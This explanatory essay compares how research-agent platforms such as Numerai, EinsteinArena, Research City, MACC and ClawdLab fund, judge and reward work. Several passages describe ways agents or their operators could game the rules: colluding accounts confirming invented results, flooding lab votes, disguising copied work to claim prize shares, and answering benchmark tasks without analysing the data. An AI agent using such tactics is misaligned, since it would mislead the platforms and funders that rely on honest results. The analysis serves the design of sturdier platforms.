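Numerai, a hedge fund that trades on predictions submitted by outside data scientists, runs a staking scheme. Most participants are people with machine-learning models, though Numerai's *NumerCon 2026* reports that the company's redesigned homepage now centres on building "an AI scientist".

Numerai's *Staking* describes how participants can lock up the company's cryptocurrency, NMR, behind their own predictions, which Numerai scores over 60 days. A participant who stakes 10 NMR gets back 15 for a weighted score of 0.5 and 5 for a score of −0.5. Numerai scores unstaked predictions the same way but gives them no weight in the combined forecast that guides its trading. The company argues that random or hostile submissions sometimes do well by luck, and that a willingness to risk NMR separates serious predictions from noise.

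How well a stake deters bad work depends on the payoffs. In rounds from 6 November 2026 onwards, a stake can gain up to 200% but can't lose more than 100%. A guesser who scores +1.5 or −1.5 with equal probability would gain 150% half the time and lose 100% the other half, for an average profit of 25% with no skill. This matters only if scores get that large.

Numerai plans a further rule, for rounds from 14 November, that would close much of this gap. It would reduce gains, but not losses, for predictions that change a lot between rounds. On Numerai's scale of change, the rule would leave the full gain up to 0.1, about 3.6% of it at 0.5 and almost none at 1. Someone who made new guesses each round would lose nearly all the profit, but someone who kept submitting the same arbitrary ranking might not.

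Many people will submit work they don't back with money. In an older forum post, *The Un-Meta Model*, a participant counted about 6,400 models in one Numerai round, of which 3,400 had stakes, and estimated that only about 80 models earned enough for a reasonable full-time income. These figures don't show whether the staked models were better. Numerai's combined forecast might beat most individual models even without stakes, because averaging many predictions cancels some of their errors. A fair test would compare forecasts from participants randomly assigned to stake or not to stake.

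### Who decides that the work was bad?

Numerai calculates the scores itself, but they depend mostly on market prices. It destroys the NMR that participants lose, so no judge collects a loser's stake. According to Numerai's *NMR token data*, the company chose to pay in NMR instead of dollars precisely because it can destroy NMR. Numerai could still benefit from participants' losses, since destroying tokens could raise the value of those it holds. But this is safer than letting a reviewer keep half of a $300 stake, which would give the reviewer $150 for every guilty verdict.

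Research rarely has an answer as clear as a market price. Traxia leaves the final decision on a new paper to a human arbiter, and a human editorial board would handle retractions for agents no longer in service. Its conflict-of-interest check compares the training histories of reviewing agents, so it would not detect a reviewer that had staked on the paper under review.

The basic condition shows how serious that conflict could be. Suppose a reviewer will lose a $300 stake if a paper is retracted, and a dishonest verdict can save it. If the platform overturns 10% of dishonest verdicts and the reviewer has $200 of future earnings to lose, the platform would need to require a second stake of $2,800 to keep the reviewer honest. Barring people from judging work they have staked on would be much cheaper, but the platform would have to know which accounts belong to the same operator.

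Work may also be challenged before anyone can tell whether it is right. On Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on proposed outcomes that somebody has challenged. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026) examined 3,323 of these votes and found that 53.9% ended in a ruling of "too early", so the proposed outcome might still have turned out to be right. A research platform should likewise have a verdict that postpones a decision without slashing anyone's stake, particularly when replications take months.

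### Does staking select for skill or for wealth?

The size of a stake can show how confident an agent is. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), language models bet an invented currency on their own predictions. They were right about 74% of the time when they bet 1,000 coins or fewer, and 168 times out of 170 when they bet at least 40,000. All the models started with 1 million coins, so large bets couldn't simply be the result of some models starting with more. No model lost money in any round, so the experiment is little guide to how models behave when they face real losses.

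People on an open platform start with very different amounts of money. If one participant stakes $1,000 on a mediocre forecast and another stakes $10 on an excellent one, the mediocre forecast gets 99% of the weight. Participants in the forum thread *Numerai Fireside Chat Aftermath* noted that stakes become a weaker signal when accounts stake very different amounts, and worried that the combined forecast was coming to depend on fewer models. Lui and Sun found that rewards on Bittensor followed stake more closely than performance.

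Skilled participants' stakes grow over time, but catching up with unskilled participants who staked more can take years. Numerai calculates that a steady gain of 10% per round, with all winnings restaked, would increase a participant's stake by about 47% over 260 rounds, or roughly a year. At that rate, a participant who started with $1,000 would need about 12 years to catch up with an unskilled participant who started with $100,000 and broke even.

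High minimum stakes make entry harder. *Towards an Optimal Staking Design* (2024) found that blockchain networks with higher minimum stakes tended to have a smaller share of their tokens staked. This is only a correlation, and the holders were securing networks rather than backing research. But under AME's recommended stake-to-pay ratio of seven to one, a research agent with $20 could take only jobs that paid less than $3.

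One participant in the Numerai thread suggested weighting models by how each account divides its own stake. Someone who put 90% of their money on one model and 10% on another would show which they trusted more, whether they had $10 or $10,000. If every account had the same total influence, a larger total stake would not directly bring more weight. But an operator could open more accounts to gain influence, so this scheme would also need an identity check.

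## Should a platform fund proposals in advance or reward results afterwards?

An agent with $20 can't put up a $300 stake or finance a long project. If a platform pays only for results, the operator covers the whole cost until the work passes a test. Advance funding removes that burden, but the platform then has to choose projects before it has results to test.

Funding proposals in advance and rewarding results afterwards can have the same expected cost to the platform. Suppose a project costs $100 and succeeds 5% of the time. An operator breaks even on average only if a success earns $2,000, and a platform that makes $100 grants to such projects also spends an average of $2,000 per success. But rewarding results shifts the risk from the platform to the operator. An operator with $200 can try twice and has a 90% chance of ending up with nothing, while a platform with $10,000 can fund 100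 attempts and has a better than 99% chance of at least one success.

The weakness of advance funding is that it rewards persuasive proposals. Suppose 20 of 100 proposals are sound, and judges approve 80% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones. They fund 16 of each, so at $100 per grant the platform spends $200 per sound project. If agents learn to write more persuasively and judges approve half of the unsound proposals, that figure rises to $350.

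An unreliable test of results wastes money in the same way, but a judge of results can also read the code, and logs that don't exist when a proposal is submitted. In experiments by Luo and colleagues, access to code and logs helped a language model detect flaws.

Trustworthy tests are also harder to build than they look. James Zou, a developer of EinsteinArena, told a conference that agents could solve 20 to 50% of the tasks in some data-science benchmarks without looking at the data (AI Engineer, *Einstein Arena*, 2026). A platform that paid for correct answers to those tasks would often pay agents that had not analysed the data.

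### EinsteinArena's public verifiers

EinsteinArena avoids much of this difficulty by choosing mathematical problems whose answers a program can check. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform, which opened on 19 March 2026. Each problem has a public verifier, leaderboard and discussion board. The reward is a place in the ranking. Agents can download the verifier and the best solutions, work offline, and submit only when they have an improvement. Publishing the verifier does little harm if the check is exact, because an answer that passes is correct even if the agent knew how it would be checked.

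To register, an agent must find a number that, when combined with a random value from the server and hashed with SHA-256, gives an output starting with $k$ zero bits. Finding one by trial and error takes about $2^k$ attempts on average, or roughly a million if $k$ is 20. A single registration takes little computation, but a thousand take a thousand times as much.

Solving the puzzle proves only that a computer has done some work. Zou describes it as a way for entrants to prove that they are AI agents, but a person could run the same short program. EinsteinArena also doesn't require agents to identify their operators. The leaderboard shows one solution per agent for each problem, but an operator who solves several puzzles can have several entries.

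An agent takes first place only if it beats the leading score by a minimum amount, which the organisers set for each problem. Without this rule, an agent could download the leading solution, improve the last decimal place and take first place. But a high minimum would exclude real progress. The Tammes problem, for example, asks how to spread 50 points over a sphere so that the closest two are as far apart as possible, and the new record beats the old one by only 0.0000002.

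EinsteinArena doesn't store submissions that fail to improve an agent's own best score, so agents can warn others about dead ends only by posting on the discussion boards. Another language model screens the posts before they appear.

Public verifiers still need repairs. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, which was too few to tell touching spheres from spheres that overlapped very slightly, so the organisers raised the precision to 80 digits. Another verifier, for a problem about prime numbers, tests one constraint at ten million random points, so a solution that broke the constraint at one point in a hundred million would pass about 90% of the time.

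### Eleven records by May 2026

Bianchi and colleagues report that agents had set new records on 11 of the platform's 15 active problems by May 2026. *EinsteinArena* (2026), a post by Together AI, the company behind the platform, had already reported 11 records in April, but the May table lists two different problems in place of two from the April list.

Some of the records are more impressive than others. Bianchi and colleagues say that all 11 beat every earlier human or AI solution, but they also cite the prime-number problem as an example of one where people already had much better solutions. Their table compares the agents' result on that problem with one from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system. On Erdős's minimum overlap problem, the organisers' own agents held the record in April, and more than ten agents had failed to beat it. SimpleTES, a separate AI system, has since beaten that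 record.

### From 593 spheres to 604

The best-known result concerns the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere without overlapping. It is 6 for circles on a flat surface and 12 for spheres in three dimensions. In 11 dimensions the number is unknown, so mathematicians look for larger valid arrangements, each raising the lower bound. According to HIIT's *Researcher cracks new ‘kissing number’ bounds*, Mikhail Ganzhinov, a doctoral researcher at Aalto University, established a lower bound of 592. AlphaEvolve raised it to 593.

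The organisers of EinsteinArena asked for arrangements of 594 spheres and scored each by its total overlap, with 0 for a valid one. Scoring near misses can go wrong. In Ganesan's project, an invalid quantum code outscored a genuine one. EinsteinArena's rule was safe, at least when overlap was calculated to enough digits, because every entry had the same number of spheres and no invalid entry could score 0.

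For some time, agents made small improvements to an arrangement with an overlap of about 0.156. On 8 April, an agent called alpha_omega_agents submitted a very different arrangement with an overlap of 0.0119. Several agents reduced this further. One of them, KawaiiCorgi, switched to a smoother measure of error that was easier to minimise and reduced the overlap to about $10^{-50}$. It then found that certain products of the spheres' coordinates were almost whole numbers. Making them exactly whole produced a valid arrangement of 594 spheres.

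By contrast, Bianchi and colleagues write that after the bound reached 594, "we had agents build on their result" to add ten more spheres, reaching 604. Rounding to whole numbers worked up to 600. An agent then found that all the arrangements from 594 to 600 shared 496 spheres, kept those, and added 108 in a new pattern.

| Lower bound | Who found the arrangement | Who chose the direction |
|---|---|---|
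| 592 | Ganzhinov | Ganzhinov |
| 593 | AlphaEvolve | Google DeepMind |
| 594 | Several competing agents | Organisers set the target; agents and their operators chose the methods |
| 604 | Agents extending the 594 arrangement | Organisers told agents to continue |

Competition on the platform therefore accounts directly for one of the 11 added spheres. The other ten relied on its methods, but they are better evidence that agents can extend a good result when told to. Even the work up to 594 may have included human help, since the platform doesn't record what operators do. Together AI reports that a student gave suggestions to the agent ClaudeExplorer throughout its work on a different problem.

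Zou says no agent could have reached the result alone. AI Engineer points out that his talk included no controlled comparison separating the effect of collaboration from that of total computing effort. A test could give one agent as much computing time as all the competitors used together, without access to their solutions.

### What do agents get for ideas that others finish?

The agent alpha_omega_agents made the largest advance toward 594, but KawaiiCorgi finished the arrangement and got the perfect score. The leaderboard gives no credit for supplying the starting point. Agents still shared their work when only rank was at stake, but monetary rewards could make them less willing to do so.

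Suppose first place pays $100, and an agent with a promising arrangement needs $5 more of computing time to finish it. The agent can collect $95 after costs if it waits to publish until it has finished. If it publishes now, another agent has a 60% chance of finishing first, which reduces its expected payout to $40 at most. An agent that can't finish alone has no financial reason to publish either, although this is when sharing would be most useful. Bianchi and colleagues acknowledge the tension between competing and sharing, and worry that a leaderboard may favour quick gains over slower but more promising work.

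A platform could share the prize among contributors. To study how solutions developed, Bianchi and colleagues described each kissing-number submission by 140 features and calculated its similarity to earlier ones as

$$s = e^{-d/m},$$

where $d$ is the distance between two submissions' features and $m$ is the median distance over all pairs. They treated the most similar earlier submission by another agent as a parent if $s$ was at least 0.48, a cut-off they chose by hand. The finisher might then receive $50, the parent $30 and the parent's parent $20. But similarity doesn't prove copying, and once it affected payment, agents could disguise their sources or insert near-copies into the chain to claim a share.

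### Research City's grants

In Research City, labs of agents receive computing time for a proposal instead of a result. The mayor, a human governor, issues a call with a topic, a budget and a time limit. In each lab that receives it, agents called principal investigators decide whether to propose a project. The city records refusals and the reasons for them, so if many agents cite the same fault, the mayor can correct the call before spending anything.

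The three language-model judges score each proposal separately, one for method, one for value and one for boldness. The best proposals receive grants until the call's budget runs out. A principal investigator with a grant directs about a hundred other agents, and any computing credit left over returns to the common pool.

About 150 proposals led to a few tens of funded projects, with no human involvement needed between the opening of a call and the first reports. The boldness judge scored proposals roughly twelve points lower than the other two judges did. If the ranking used the average of the three scores, this gap alone wouldn't change the order, because it would lower every proposal's average by the same four points. A bold proposal could still lose to a safe one, because the other two judges don't reward boldness. For example, a safe proposal with scores of 80, 80 and 50, the last for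 boldness, would average 70, while a bolder one with 65, 65 and 75 would average 68.

The system also includes agents called skeptics, which propose replications and compete for the same credit as other agents. They don't exchange messages with the agents whose work they test. A lab that runs a replication loses no credit if the original claim fails, as with a replication bounty that pays the same for either outcome. Asaria and colleagues have not decided whether a well-run negative result should count as a success in a lab's reputation. If it doesn't count, labs would still have a reason to avoid risky tests.

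A platform that funds proposals in advance still needs to check the work afterwards. After judges had scored the proposal for one funded project, an agent looked through the list of jobs on the shared computers, mistook another lab's experiment for its own earlier work and cited its results.

### The disputed 30% saving

The mayor's first call was for improvements to pretraining, the initial and usually most expensive stage of training a language model. The labs became interested in "growth", or building a large model from a smaller, already trained one. An early project found a small gain but left open whether the cost should include training the smaller model.

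Whether growing a large model from a smaller one is worthwhile can depend on whether the computing spent on the smaller model is counted. Suppose training the large model from scratch takes 100 units of computing, while growing it takes 60 after 30 units spent on the smaller model. The saving is 40% if those 30 units are left out and 10% if they are included.

In response to a later call, another lab rebuilt the whole training process and counted the computing used for the smaller model. It reported 17% lower perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) than training from scratch, and estimated that the method could reach the same quality with about 30% less computing. The lab ran each method three times, and the gap between the methods was nearly a hundred times larger than the variation among the runs from scratch. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but a fault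 in the rebuilt process could have affected every run in the same way.

Other labs tested the claim and did not all agree, so the mayor opened another call to settle it. The grants paid for the labs' tests on both sides of the dispute, whereas a platform that paid only for confirmed results could not yet determine which labs to pay. Advance funding has this advantage whether or not the 30% figure turns out to be right.

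Nobody outside the project has reviewed the papers. Asaria and colleagues have not compared Research City with other ways of organising agents on equal computing budgets, but they plan to give the same calls and budget to unorganised agents and to agents under a central planner. They cite a small study by Liu and colleagues in which 16 agents with review panels and reputations produced better findings than independent agents with the same budget. So far, Research City shows that a grant cycle can run mostly without people, but not that grants buy more good research per dollar. The mayor wrote each later call in response to the labs' papers, so human judgement helped steer the work towards the disputed result.

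### MACC's payments for reproduction

*MACC* (Oyama, Sakurai and Kashima, 2026) proposes a competition that would reward agents for results and for reproducing them. Independent agents would analyse a common dataset and post their models, settings and scores in a shared workspace. When one agent reproduced another's result under the same conditions, both would receive a reward, which would give the original agent a reason to document its work clearly. The paper sets out research questions and reports no experiments.

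If a platform pays only for successful reproductions, agents will choose results that look likely to reproduce, because they earn nothing for showing that a result fails. Repeating an analysis under the same conditions can also repeat its mistakes, such as the use of leaked test answers. A platform could require new data, or at least a new random split, and also pay for well-run attempts that fail to reproduce a result.

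Collusion is another danger, which Oyama and colleagues acknowledge along with fabricated results submitted in bulk. Suppose the author of a reproduced result gets $3 and the reproducer gets $2. An operator with two accounts can invent a result with one, confirm it with the other and collect $5. If the platform picks the reproducer at random and the operator controls 2% of eligible accounts, the expected gain from an invented result falls to 10 cents. Random selection is a weaker defence if the operator can easily open more accounts.

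The other unusual idea in MACC is to let a program tune the reward rule. A neural network could set the rewards, with adjustable numbers $\theta$ that determine how much each kind of contribution earns. The program would look for

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; W(a(\theta)),$$

where $a(\theta)$ is what the agents do under a given rule and $W$ measures how well the community is doing, for instance by how fast solutions improve and how much work agents duplicate. Records from the shared workspace would guide each adjustment.

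This could find a better balance than a designer's guess, but Goodhart's law would then apply to $W$. If $W$ counts successful reproductions, the program may learn to set high rewards for easy ones. Past records can also be misleading. If reproductions used to earn nothing, the records will contain no collusion, so the program can't use them to predict that a $5 reward would attract some. Small trials of each new rule would be safer than relying on old data alone.

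### Do extra agents distort ClawdLab's judgement?

ClawdLab controls what a lab accepts. Its developers want claims to survive criticism before anyone spends laboratory time or materials on them. Every agent has one of five roles. Scouts search the literature, research analysts run analyses, critics challenge finished work, and synthesizers combine the results. The principal investigator (PI) plans the research and may do any of these tasks.

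Agents can use outside research tools through ClawdLab's servers, which record each request and its result. When an agent finishes a task, the PI checks the evidence with tools suited to the subject, such as a proof checker in mathematics. Any member can file a critique, and the lab must resolve it before a vote. Only the PI can start the vote. At least half of the active members must then vote for or against, with a minimum of two votes, and a strict majority decides.

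Weidener and colleagues argue that these rules resist Sybil attacks because an operator who adds agents to a lab only adds more scouts, analysts and critics, which increases the lab's capacity without compromising its judgement. The argument holds for one kind of attack, in which an operator adds agents to approve an unsupported claim. An honest PI won't put that claim to a vote, however many agents would approve it.

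An operator can obstruct a lab's decisions by adding enough agents to it. Suppose a lab has five honest members, including the PI, and an operator adds six agents. If all six vote against a sound result, it fails by six votes to five. If they abstain, only five of the 11 members have cast a vote that counts, which is less than half, so the lab can't decide. The six can also file critiques of every task and delay the vote. An operator would have a reason to do this if rival labs were competing for the same money.

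Extra agents don't always add useful capacity. If the PI can check 40 tasks a day and eight agents finish five each, the lab is at its limit. Eight more agents would leave half the work unchecked or lead the PI to check it less carefully.

The rules depend heavily on an honest PI. Weidener and colleagues concede this, but they call it a problem of trust in leadership rather than a Sybil problem and note that anyone can inspect the public records. The two problems are hard to separate when accounts are easy to create. A question on ClawdLab's forum can become the basis of a new lab once it attracts enough interest, and any registered person or agent may claim it. If one operator could promote a question with several accounts, claim it, and supply the PI and all the members, the lab's vote would reflect one person's opinion.

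Counting one vote per operator would deal with the flooding, and an outside PI could recheck a sample of accepted work. The developers plan to look for suspicious voting patterns before they admit outside agents. Until now, only their own agents have used the platform, so nobody has tested the rules against an operator who wants to break them.

### Paying partly in advance

A platform can also divide the payment. If it covers a share $g$ of a project's cost $c$ in advance, and the project succeeds with probability $p$, the operator breaks even when success pays

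$$R = \frac{(1-g)\,c}{p}.$$

For the $100 project with a 5% chance of success, an advance of $80 cuts the break-even prize from $2,000 to $400. An operator with $200 can make ten attempts instead of two, raising its chance of at least one success from 10% to 40%. It still loses $20 on each failure, so it has a reason not to propose projects it expects to fail. The platform should provide the advance as computing time tied to the project, since an operator could keep a cash advance and do no work.

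The share of funding a platform should pay in advance depends on the work. Problems like EinsteinArena's need little or no advance when attempts are cheap and solutions can be checked exactly. An expensive project with no quick test needs a larger advance, and probably a human reviewer, because nobody has yet shown that language-model judges can pick the proposals that will succeed.

| Design | What it pays for | Who judges | Main weakness | Evidence |
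|---|---|---|---|---|
| EinsteinArena | Better answers, with a higher rank | A public program | No credit for ideas that others finish | Running platform with 11 reported records, but no comparison at equal computing cost |
| Research City | Promising proposals, with computing time | Three language-model judges | Persuasive proposals may beat sound ones | Running system with about 150 proposals, but no outside review |
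| MACC | Results and successful reproductions | Other agents, under an automatically tuned reward rule | Authors and reproducers can collude | Proposal only |
| ClawdLab | Claims that survive criticism, with access to further resources | The PI, then a vote of the lab | A dishonest PI, or members who block sound work | Working prototype, used only by the developers' agents |
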